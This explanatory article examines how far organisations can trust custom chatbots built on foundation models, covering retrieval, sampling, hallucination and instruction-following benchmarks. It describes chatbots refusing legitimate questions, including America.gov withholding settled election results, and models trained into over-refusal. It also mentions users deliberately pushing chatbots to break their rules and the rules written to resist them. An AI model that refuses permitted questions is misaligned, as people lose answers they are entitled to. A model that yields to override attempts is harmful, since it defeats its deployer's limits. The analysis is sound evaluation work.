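# Can organisations rely on custom chatbots built on foundation models, and how should they test them first?

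## What is a custom chatbot, and what would it mean for one to be accurate?

A custom chatbot is one that an organisation makes by adding its own instructions, documents or tools to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company trained. Public bodies, law firms, hospitals and religious groups have all built them. The organisation that offers the chatbot to users is the deployer. Typically, the deployer's staff write some instructions, connect a set of documents and put the chatbot on a website or in an app, without training a model themselves.

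Deployers often justify trust in a chatbot by describing the instructions they gave it, such as to use only their guidance or not to give legal advice. However clear the instructions are, finding out whether the chatbot follows them requires asking it questions and checking its answers. With ordinary software, the gap between instructions and behaviour is often small enough to ignore, since a programmer who writes a rule capping payments at £300 can read the code and see that the cap holds. An instruction to a language model, by contrast, is more text for the model to process, and it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could do things the city's laws forbid, which is one sign that the gap matters in practice.

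The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about things like tax, benefits and visas, is a useful example because the government has published details of what it is made of. According to a record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the department responsible for science and technology, the chatbot's design restricts it to GOV.UK content. The system also "specifically requests" that the model ignore its training data, though a request does not guarantee that it will.

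### What a question passes through

Suppose a parent opens the GOV.UK app and asks how to apply for free childcare. Ordinary code first scans for personal details, such as phone numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then sorts the question by type (a greeting, a request for advice, something GOV.UK guidance can answer), and the type determines what happens next.

If the question goes forward, the model that writes the answer receives several pieces of text together. The first is the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which come before every conversation and which users usually can't see. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), written by the team that built the chatbot, describes a prompt with clear instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and in GOV.UK style. The model also receives passages from the knowledge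 base, which is made up of the deployer's documents. For GOV.UK Chat, these are about 100,000 web pages cut into roughly 700,000 chunks. Software searches for chunks close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The input also includes the conversation so far, because a follow-up like "and for my second child?" makes no sense without it. A mistake in an earlier answer therefore becomes part of the input to the next one.

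The model turns all this into a draft answer. In the October 2025 record, the model is Claude Sonnet 4, made by the AI company Anthropic and running on Amazon's servers. An output filter, which is also a language model, then checks whether the draft's advice, language, tone and quality are within set limits, and the system withholds drafts that fail. A filter with these checks seems more likely to catch a rude answer than a politely worded wrong figure. Drafts that pass appear on the screen with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

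The deployer writes the system prompt, picks the documents, tunes the search, sets the filter's limits and designs the screen, but it does not control the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the exact version named in the GOV.UK record as deprecated on 14 April 2026 and retired from Anthropic's own service on 15 June. A deployer that reaches the model through a cloud company, as GOV.UK Chat does, depends on that company's timetable too. The model can also change without notice, because cloud providers may swap in a new version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Model makers also set rules that take priority over the deployer's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, describes hard limits that neither users nor developers can override.

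The dependence goes further than the diagram suggests. According to the GOV.UK record, language models sort the questions, write the answers and check them, and the record lists only one text-writing model. A new version of that model could therefore change all three steps at once. The search also relies on a model from Amazon, which converts text into the numbers that the search compares.

### How the model produces its text

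A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and the calculation runs again with that token added to the text. The usual formula gives a token with score *s* a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If a benefits chatbot has written "The grant is £" and the only likely continuations are "300" and "250", with "300" scoring one point higher, then at a temperature of 1, "300" is about 2.7 times as likely, so 73% of answers give £300 and 27% give £250. At a temperature of 0.5, the split is 88 to 12. No step in the procedure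 checks the figure against a document. Retrieving a passage that contains "£300" helps because having it in the input raises the score of "300".

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, removes most of the variation, but the same question can still get different answers. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to this rounding, because the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and so on how busy it is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that rounding changes the answer when the two top tokens have nearly equal scores, because a change in the last digit can then reverse their order. Once one token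 differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

Ordinary causes of inconsistent answers probably matter more for a deployer. An edited page, different search results, a longer conversation or a new model version can change the answer even when the user types the same words. A good answer in a demonstration therefore shows that the chatbot can give that answer, but it is weak evidence of what the next hundred people who ask will get.

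### Five ways to fail

A chatbot's answer can be accurate in two senses. It is correct if it is true, or matches what qualified experts would say. It is faithful if the documents supplied to the model support it. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary says the regulator rejected it. The summary is unfaithful, and would be even if the article were wrong.

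A third term, abstention, covers cases where there is no answer to judge because the chatbot declines to answer or says the answer isn't known. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, treats abstention as a spectrum from a flat refusal to a reply that declines but then offers a guess.

Suppose a benefits office offers a winter heating grant of £300, with a deadline of 31 March. Only staff may tell people whether they qualify. Last year's leaflet, which gives the grant as £250, is still in the knowledge base.

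| Failure | The chatbot's answer | True? | Supported by the documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "The grant is £500." | No | No |
| True but unsupported | "Your energy supplier may have a hardship fund too." | Yes | No |
| Faithful to an outdated document | "The grant is £250." | No | Yes, by the old leaflet |
| Outside what the deployer permits | "On your income, you qualify." | Perhaps | Perhaps |
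| Declining a question it should answer | "I can't help with deadlines." | No claim | No claim |

The hardship-fund answer is a failure, though it may look harmless, because no document in the knowledge base mentions the fund. The model drew instead on patterns from its training, which nobody at the office keeps up to date. Another answer produced this way could be false, and it would look no different to the user.

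The chatbot did what the office asked when it gave the £250 answer, and that answer would pass a test of faithfulness. To fix it, the office needs to change the folder of documents rather than the system prompt. The answer about qualifying fails even if it is entirely correct, because the office has reserved that judgement for its staff.

Deployers find declining to answer the easiest failure to forgive, but a claimant who misses the deadline because of it is still £300 worse off. Declining is often right, though, and GOV.UK Chat is designed to decline questions outside government guidance. How sure a chatbot should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L*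 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. The hard part for a benefits office would be choosing *L*, for which there is no formula.

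The table doesn't cover every problem. A reply that gives the £300 but leaves out the deadline is true, supported and permitted, but it could still cause someone to miss out on the grant.

Most people call a chatbot's inaccuracies "hallucinations", but researchers don't agree on what the term covers. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. *HAD* (2025) uses a similar definition, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides this broad category into factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge or can't be verified, and faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the supplied material. Kalai and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a confident and plausible falsehood. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for defining hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input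 or the training data, and treating errors about the world as a separate problem called factuality.

Because of these differences, two evaluators could read the same hundred transcripts, make no mistakes, and report different hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues would count the £250 answer as a hallucination, but it isn't one under the *HalluLens* definition because it matches a document in the input. The hardship-fund answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination if answers must be supported by the supplied documents.

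### What one accuracy figure hides

Even when answers are clearly right or wrong, an accuracy percentage can mislead because it doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

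Models have improved a great deal since, but one that does best on one measure can still do badly on another. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which works out as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. So about 12% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or partly answered the remaining questions, roughly 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully right, which here is 12 out of 21, or more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

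The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria rather than a single figure. They include groundedness (its word for faithfulness), answer rate, factual accuracy and completeness, and each revision has to improve at least one criterion without making the others worse. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy and, separately, an 88% answer rate for questions within the chatbot's scope. If the 90% is a share of the answers given, as the text suggests, then out of 100 such questions about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The 9 inaccurate answers are less serious than they may sound, because the assessors apply a strict standard and "inaccurate" often means that the chatbot dealt with only part of the question. The team checks facts against GOV.UK's own pages, so some of the 79 could be wrong if they repeated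 an out-of-date page.

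## Why do instructions not settle what the chatbot will say?

Suppose the benefits office adds "Never tell people whether they qualify" to its system prompt. When a claimant asks, the model scores the possible next tokens in the usual way, but the text it computes the scores from now includes that line. An opening such as "Our staff can check that" scores higher than before, and "You qualify" scores lower but is still one of the options.

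Suppose these two openings are the only candidates and the line gives the permitted one a lead of 5 points. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot breaks the rule about 0.7% of the time. But the claimant's message is also part of the input. If the claimant writes that the office is shut, the deadline is tonight and a rough idea would do, the lead might shrink to 2 points, and the chatbot would break the rule 12% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would keep to the rule in both conversations, but it would break it every time in any conversation where "You qualify" scored higher.

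### How models learn whose instructions come first

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, usually with markers showing where each part begins. It gives more weight to the system prompt, which the deployer writes, because its maker trained it to. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described this ranking as an instruction hierarchy, in which the model should follow the more trusted source when two instructions conflict. The deployer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above text returned by tools, which are software the model can use, such as a search engine or a customer database.

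*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model only learns this ranking from examples. The common comparison to privileges on a computer is therefore misleading, because an operating system checks every request against a list of permissions. How well a model learns the ranking depends on the examples. When Mu and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on realistic system prompts, it overtook GPT-4o-mini on every test they ran, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini with its instruction-hierarchy methods. They also noticed that DeepSeek R1's published format put the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker, and R1 did poorly on many of the tests. So a deployer that switches models may find that the same system prompt has a weaker effect.

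Training has continued to improve, but it is difficult. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, that a model can learn to refuse too much, since a model that refuses everything never breaks a prohibition. Their training method raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those tests use people who are trying to defeat the model, so the remaining 6% isn't an estimate of how often it would fail with ordinary users. People who try to make a chatbot break its rules sometimes succeed, and a deployer should assume that a few will try.

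### What weakens an instruction

Most of the causes can arise without anyone meaning harm, and a common one is vague or conflicting rules. The benefits office might tell its chatbot to give complete answers and also never to say who qualifies. A claimant then writes, "I earn £14,000 a year. Is it worth applying?" A complete answer would include the income limit, which would tell the claimant whether they qualify. Two members of staff could disagree about what the rules require, and the chatbot might likewise answer the same question differently on different days. Even a consistent policy takes work to apply, because the model has to find the relevant rules and work out how they depend on each other. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard models did much better when the researchers had already organised the relevant part of the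 policy.

Conflicts also arise when a user asks for something outside the chatbot's assigned task. Mu and colleagues used a system prompt that told an assistant to write sales emails and avoid other topics. The user then asked it to email Apple's Tim Cook for help cancelling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained that it was there to help with sales. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts over how to carry out a task, and that current models do not yet handle goal conflicts satisfactorily.

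Chatbots also become less likely to follow all their instructions as the number of rules grows. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. The five models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, coped reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as more were added. The test used short conversations in which nobody argued with the chatbot. Some decline is expected even if a model follows each rule equally well, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, follows all 20 only 36% of the time. Real system prompts in the researchers' collection had about five checkable rules on average, and a public body's prompt could easily have more, since each complaint tends to lead to another rule.

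In a long conversation, the system prompt becomes a small part of the input. If a claimant spends twenty messages getting a benefits chatbot to translate letters from a landlord, most of the input will show an assistant translating letters. The model is then likely to translate the next letter too, even if the system prompt told it to stick to benefits. Mu and colleagues tested this by filling conversations with 5, 10 or 20 examples of unrelated tasks. When the examples came as separate turns, the model strayed more from the system prompt as their number rose. The number made less difference when all the examples were in one message. These results come from a small model that the researchers had already trained to follow system prompts.

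Users can press a chatbot to depart from its instructions openly, as when a claimant insists on a yes or no, or by accident. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes a case where the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user innocently asks for a couple of examples. Across 32 model configurations, models satisfied the system prompt in 96.6% of tests when the user's request was compatible with it, and in 84.6% when it wasn't. A deployer that tests its chatbot only with compatible requests is measuring something closer to the higher figure. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found that models that follow a system prompt well in text don't necessarily do so when the conversation includes images, which matters if claimants can send photographs of their letters.

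What the model learned in training also affects its answers. A British benefits chatbot may say that the tax year ends on 31 December if its model was trained on a lot of text about American taxes. Saying in the system prompt that the office is in Britain makes 5 April more likely, but the association is still in the model. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data. When the tests were repeated with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures became much rarer but didn't disappear.

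Small changes of wording can have large effects. McCauley and colleagues tested the same rules in a plain version and in a version with a sentence or two telling the model to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, DeepSeek V3.1's score dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. This last version is harder to pass, because the model has to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the drop doesn't prove that it broke the original rule more often. Still, a deployer that adds a scripted refusal may not get the improvement it expects.

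Translation can have the same kind of effect. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated a customer-service test into Japanese. They found that an instruction about output format, which was harmless in English, led the model Kimi-K3 to send users computer-readable data instead of ordinary sentences.

### Limits that software can enforce

An ordinary program can enforce some rules, whatever the model does. The benefits office could write twenty approved replies and have the model output only a number from 1 to 20, and a program would then display the matching reply. The model might choose the wrong reply, but no claimant would read an amount that the office hadn't written. If twenty replies are too few, the model can write the sentences while a program fills in the £300 from a database.

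Developers can enforce some rules more reliably outside the model than through the prompt. McCauley and colleagues found that when the system prompt prohibited all tool use but the user's request invited it, models complied only 53.2% of the time on average. A developer can instead guarantee compliance with any model by leaving the tools unconnected. Mu and colleagues found that adding a list of banned words to the system prompt made their tests considerably harder for models, yet a simple text search finds a banned word every time.

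Code often can't check the rules deployers care about most. For example, a text search can't reliably detect whether a paragraph amounts to telling someone they qualify. GOV.UK Chat uses its output filter for such judgements, but the filter can also make mistakes. A fixed list of replies doesn't help anyone whose question the office didn't foresee, and an outdated amount, such as last year's £250, stays wrong until somebody edits it. It is probably sensible for most deployers to put amounts, deadlines and permissions in code and cover the rest with tested instructions.

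### How well current models follow their instructions

Mu and colleagues built one of the earlier realistic tests, RealGuardrails. It uses 14 system prompts taken from real chatbots, 239 handwritten messages that either fit the prompt or conflict with it, and 504 conversations designed to distract the model. GPT-4o marked the replies, and on a sample it agreed with the researchers' marking 94% of the time. o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), did substantially better than GPT-4o, which was also tested. The gain was largest where the model had to find the relevant rule among other text, and smaller where it had to choose between the deployer's instructions and the user's.

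*IH-Benchmark*, from July 2026, covers newer models. It includes 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and each model went through them five times. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the system prompt. Of the models that McCauley and colleagues report in detail, GPT 5.4 had the highest overall average and Qwen 3 235B the lowest.

| Kind of rule in the system prompt | Average of 32 configurations | GPT 5.4 | Qwen 3 235B |
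|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | 97.9% | 72.6% |
| What a tool may be used on | 91.5% | 100% | 74.9% |
| Format and wording | 84.5% | 97.9% | 62.0% |
| Accurate and complete reporting of a source | 84.5% | 98.8% | 55.5% |
| Keeping information private | 82.0% | 95.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether a tool may be used at all | 71.0% | 100% | 41.3% |
| Overall | 84.6% | 98.3% | 60.4% |

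The top row could easily mislead a deployer, because keeping to the subject is the easiest thing to notice in a demonstration and models are good at it. They did much worse, averaging 68.7%, at keeping in details that the system prompt required them to report from a record. The benefits office's chatbot, for example, might never stray from benefits but sometimes leave out the deadline because the claimant asked for a short answer.

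Other tests look at whole tasks. In the best-known, *τ-bench* (2024), one model plays a customer-service agent with a written policy and some tools, and a second model plays a customer with a goal. The original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026), and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. A later version, τ²-bench, adds telephone support. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), its tasks include some where the agent must refuse and others where it must act, so a model can't do well by refusing everybody.

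In October 2026 Yano and colleagues published results for recent models on their corrected Japanese version. Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of airline tasks, 84.5% of retail tasks and 99.4% of telecom tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.7%, 83.0% and 90.9%. The agents didn't cause all of the failures. The researchers used a model to classify the causes of 63 failed retail attempts by another system, GLM-5.2, and it attributed 23 to the agent and 36 to the simulated customer.

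These tests have also had faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the others had problems such as answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights the policy said it couldn't cancel. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of airline and retail tasks were still invalid in the revised test, and that the scoring left out attempts in which the agent repeatedly sent an empty reply. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, sent nothing in half of its airline attempts and scored 93.3%, but only 28.7% when empty replies counted as failures. A deployer that uses a published score or scoring program should check how it treats empty replies.

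A more basic limitation is that the policy in τ-bench is always right, as *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when the deployer's own instructions contradict each other.

The newest test in the family is closer to the situation of a large organisation. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 internal documents and 97 customer tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the bank's rules for that card and the customer's transaction history. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. The average task required nearly ten actions in the bank's systems,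 so these figures are too pessimistic for a chatbot that only answers questions.

Models have become much better at following instructions. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, about twice the best result in March. On *IH-Benchmark*, GPT 5.2 followed the system prompt in 90.8% of cases where other instructions conflicted with it, and its successor GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3%. A deployer that picks a strong current model and writes a short, clear system prompt can expect the model to follow it in the great majority of conversations. But at 50,000 conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would still mean 500 failures.

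### Getting it right every time

An average success rate doesn't measure how consistently a chatbot handles the same task. The τ-bench family measures this with pass^k (read "pass to the power k"), which counts a task only if the agent solves it in all *k* attempts (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). If a chatbot has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. So if eight claimants ask the benefits chatbot the same question, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer.

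To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. For each task, they calculate the fraction of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), and then average these fractions over all the tasks. If a task succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, its pass^1 is 75%. Its pass^4 is 21%, because 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes.

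The 43% figure assumes that the chatbot has the same 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always got 90% of the questions right and always got the other 10% wrong, its average would still be 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% too. Asking each question once would reveal all of this consistent chatbot's failures, and the office could fix them. If the chatbot were inconsistent, a single round of testing would miss most of the questions it sometimes gets wrong, because it would answer each one correctly nine times out of ten.

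Real models seem to fall in between. In the banking test, no model scored above 13.4% on pass^4. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, pass^4 would have been about 0.4%, so the models must have solved some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever. An agent can also be consistently wrong. On Princeton's cleaned-up airline tasks, one agent with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50 out of 1 for getting the same outcome on repeated runs, while another with only 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69, largely because it kept failing.

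### America.gov's first two days

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that uses official government sources to answer questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it runs on two foundation models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Journalists immediately asked it about things the president disputes. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot replied that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the 2020 result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming is largely due to human emissions. It also called the Pentagon the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand it as the Department of War.

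The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions. The next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. For another colleague, in Florida, the reply depended on whether he asked who won or what federal sources say about who won. By the time Lotz's article came out that day, the chatbot was answering her questions again.

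In *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report published by The Straits Times, AFP could not establish whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. Someone at the White House may have ordered the refusals, but on the same day the chatbot was still contradicting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, which would be odd if the aim was to protect him from contradiction.

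David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz three mundane explanations. A question about an election result may be so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that chance decides whether it gets an answer. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours and shows them to later visitors, so two people asking at the same moment could get replies produced at different times. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the chatbot's guardrails could also be steering it towards what the president or his party wants. The instructions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening. New York's MyCity chatbot also gave changing answers, although there was no political dispute that could explain them.

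This case separates three things that deployers tend to treat as one, namely what they want the chatbot to say, what is true, and what it says. On the first day, the chatbot answered correctly and contradicted the president. On the second, it gave some people the correct answer and refused to answer others. The refusals weren't false, but they left unanswered a question that official records settle. What the deployer wanted is the hardest of the three to establish. The president has his claims about the 2020 election, the White House told reporters that it wanted the site to give "the most accurate and reliable federal information", and the hidden system prompt may specify something else. A rule against "political commentary" doesn't resolve this, because the model still has to classify an election result as commentary or fact.

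## How much does giving the chatbot trusted documents help?

Trusted documents usually improve a chatbot's answers, and they let the deployer update those answers without changing the model. But for each question, the software has to find the right passage and the model has to use it properly. If either step fails, the user may get a wrong answer with a link to an official page underneath, which probably looks more trustworthy than a wrong answer without one. The risk applies as much to chatbots that search case law or scripture as to those that search benefits leaflets, although some vendors have claimed that their legal research tools don't hallucinate because they retrieve documents.

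### From a folder of documents to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words each, before anyone asks a question. Splitting can separate a rule from its conditions. For example, the benefits office's page might give the £300 in one paragraph and, further down, limit the grant to households with someone over 66. If those paragraphs are in different chunks, the model may receive only the first. Tables are especially easy to damage, since a row of figures means little without its column headings. In *Sufficient Context*, a study of how models use retrieved text, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the headings in every piece of a split table.

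Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector tends to capture the subject of a passage better than its details. Last year's leaflet and this year's page describe the same grant in almost the same words, so their vectors will be similar even though one lists the amount as £250 and the other as £300.

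When a claimant types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software then ranks the chunks, usually by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*p*₁² + … + *p*ₙ²))

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means that the texts are mostly unrelated. To see how an outdated document can rank first, suppose that vectors had only two numbers. Let the question be (4, 3), the current page (3, 4) and the old leaflet (12, 5). The current page scores 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while the leaflet scores 63/(5 × 13) = 0.97 and comes first. The formula doesn't include dates, so the office has to delete the leaflet, or label its chunks by date and filter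 out the old ones.

The search can also return a near miss, a passage on the right subject that answers a different question, such as a page about the neighbouring council's heating grant. *LatentAudit* (2026), which tests a way of detecting unsupported answers, distinguishes this from partial evidence, where the passages contain only some of the information needed and the model fluently fills in the rest. Near misses are common partly because a simple system returns the top few chunks however poorly they match, so the model receives passages even when the knowledge base can't answer the question.

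The software then inserts the chosen passages into the model's input. The answer may be missing if there are too few passages, and the model may overlook it if there are too many. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 26 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 32,000 tokens of documents and then on 128,000. The median drop in accuracy with the longer input was 10.4 percentage points.

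When the model writes its answer, it may misread a passage, add a detail from its training, or cite a source that doesn't support the sentence. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) has an example that combines the last two errors. An answer said that sesame milk is made by grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water, and cited the second passage. The method may be right, but none of the passages states it.

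The model generates these citations along with the rest of its text, so a cited page may be real and relevant but not contain the claim. *HalluHard* (2026) tested citations using a judge that followed them and read the full sources. Its 950 conversations covered law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had hallucination rates of about 30% even with web search. Without it, Opus 4.5's rate was about 60%. The questions were deliberately hard and the sources came from the open web, so a chatbot that answers simple questions from a tidy set of documents should do much better. Still, a deployer that displays links should have someone check that they support the answers.

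### Letting the model search for itself

Ordinary retrieval searches once, typically using the user's own words. In agentic retrieval, the model writes its own search queries and may use the results to search again before it answers. Suppose a claimant writes, "My mother moved in with me in January. Does that change my heating grant?" The answer might depend on three pages: one about the grant, one about who counts as part of a household, and one about when a change of circumstances takes effect. If a single search had an independent 85% chance of finding each page, it would find all three only 61% of the time. With agentic retrieval, the model can search again for a missing page if it detects the gap.

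Repeated searching makes the chatbot slower. It also makes it harder to test, because the model may search differently each time someone asks the same question. A poor first search can misdirect the later ones. Many agentic systems also filter or summarise what they find, so the model that writes the answer may be working from another model's summary, which can introduce mistakes.

Filtering can also remove too much. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared six set-ups of one retrieval system on 76 questions each. Average faithfulness was above 0.96 out of 1 in all six, but the lowest score for a single answer, 0.667, came from a set-up that combined agentic retrieval with aggressive filtering. The paper suggests that such filtering can leave the model with too little text to support a complicated answer. A single low score is weak evidence for this, but a deployer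 can easily check how much text remains after filtering.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Suppose the benefits office's chatbot receives 10,000 questions that its documents can answer. The search finds the right passage for 85% of them, or 8,500. The model answers 95% of these correctly, which gives 8,075 correct answers and 425 wrong ones. The search misses the right passage for the other 1,500 questions. The chatbot declines to answer 60% of these, or 900, and guesses on the remaining 600. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds 150 correct answers and 450 wrong ones.

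In total, 82.25% of the answers are correct, 8.75% are wrong and 9% are abstentions. Guessing without the right passage causes slightly more of the wrong answers than misusing a passage does, even though the passage is missing for only 15% of questions. The table shows what would happen if the office completely fixed one fault and left the others alone.

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
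|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.25% | 8.75% | 9% |
| The search always finds the passage | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| The model always uses a found passage correctly | 86.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| The chatbot always abstains when the passage is missing | 80.75% | 4.25% | 15% |

Abstaining whenever the passage is missing removes just over half of the wrong answers, the largest reduction. It also loses the 150 lucky guesses and leaves more claimants without an answer. Perfect search removes slightly fewer wrong answers but adds far more correct ones.

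The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues can help an organisation decide what to improve first. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, perfect search scores best when *L* is below 17, and perfect abstention scores best only when *L* is above 23. So an office whose mistakes are mostly an inconvenience should work on its search first, while a service whose mistakes could injure someone might reasonably start with abstention. Guessing is a poor choice for either, because a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses less than a third of what a right one gains.

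No office will fix a fault completely, but halving each fault gives the same order. Wrong answers fall to 6.5% with better abstention, 6.6% with better use of the passages and 6.9% with better search. These figures are close enough that the office could start with whichever fault is cheapest to fix. The order also depends on the starting figures. If the chatbot already abstained 80% of the time when the passage was missing, misused passages would cause nearly twice as many wrong answers as guessing would. The office can find out which fault causes the most wrong answers by checking a sample of them to see whether the right passage was in the model's input.

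### Do models abstain when the passages fall short?

Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, last year's leaflet is sufficient for a question about the size of the grant.

One study tested several 2024 models on 115 difficult questions. People had judged the supplied passages sufficient to answer 55% of them. With sufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 82% and 86% of questions correctly. With insufficient passages, the three models declined to answer 50% to 62% of questions and answered 15% to 40% wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate rose the most, from 3% with sufficient passages to 37% with insufficient ones. Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, so the differences between models may be partly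 due to chance.

The passages also seemed to make models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval made many of the questions answerable. But models also gave wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, which suggests that they often treat a related passage as if it contained the answer.

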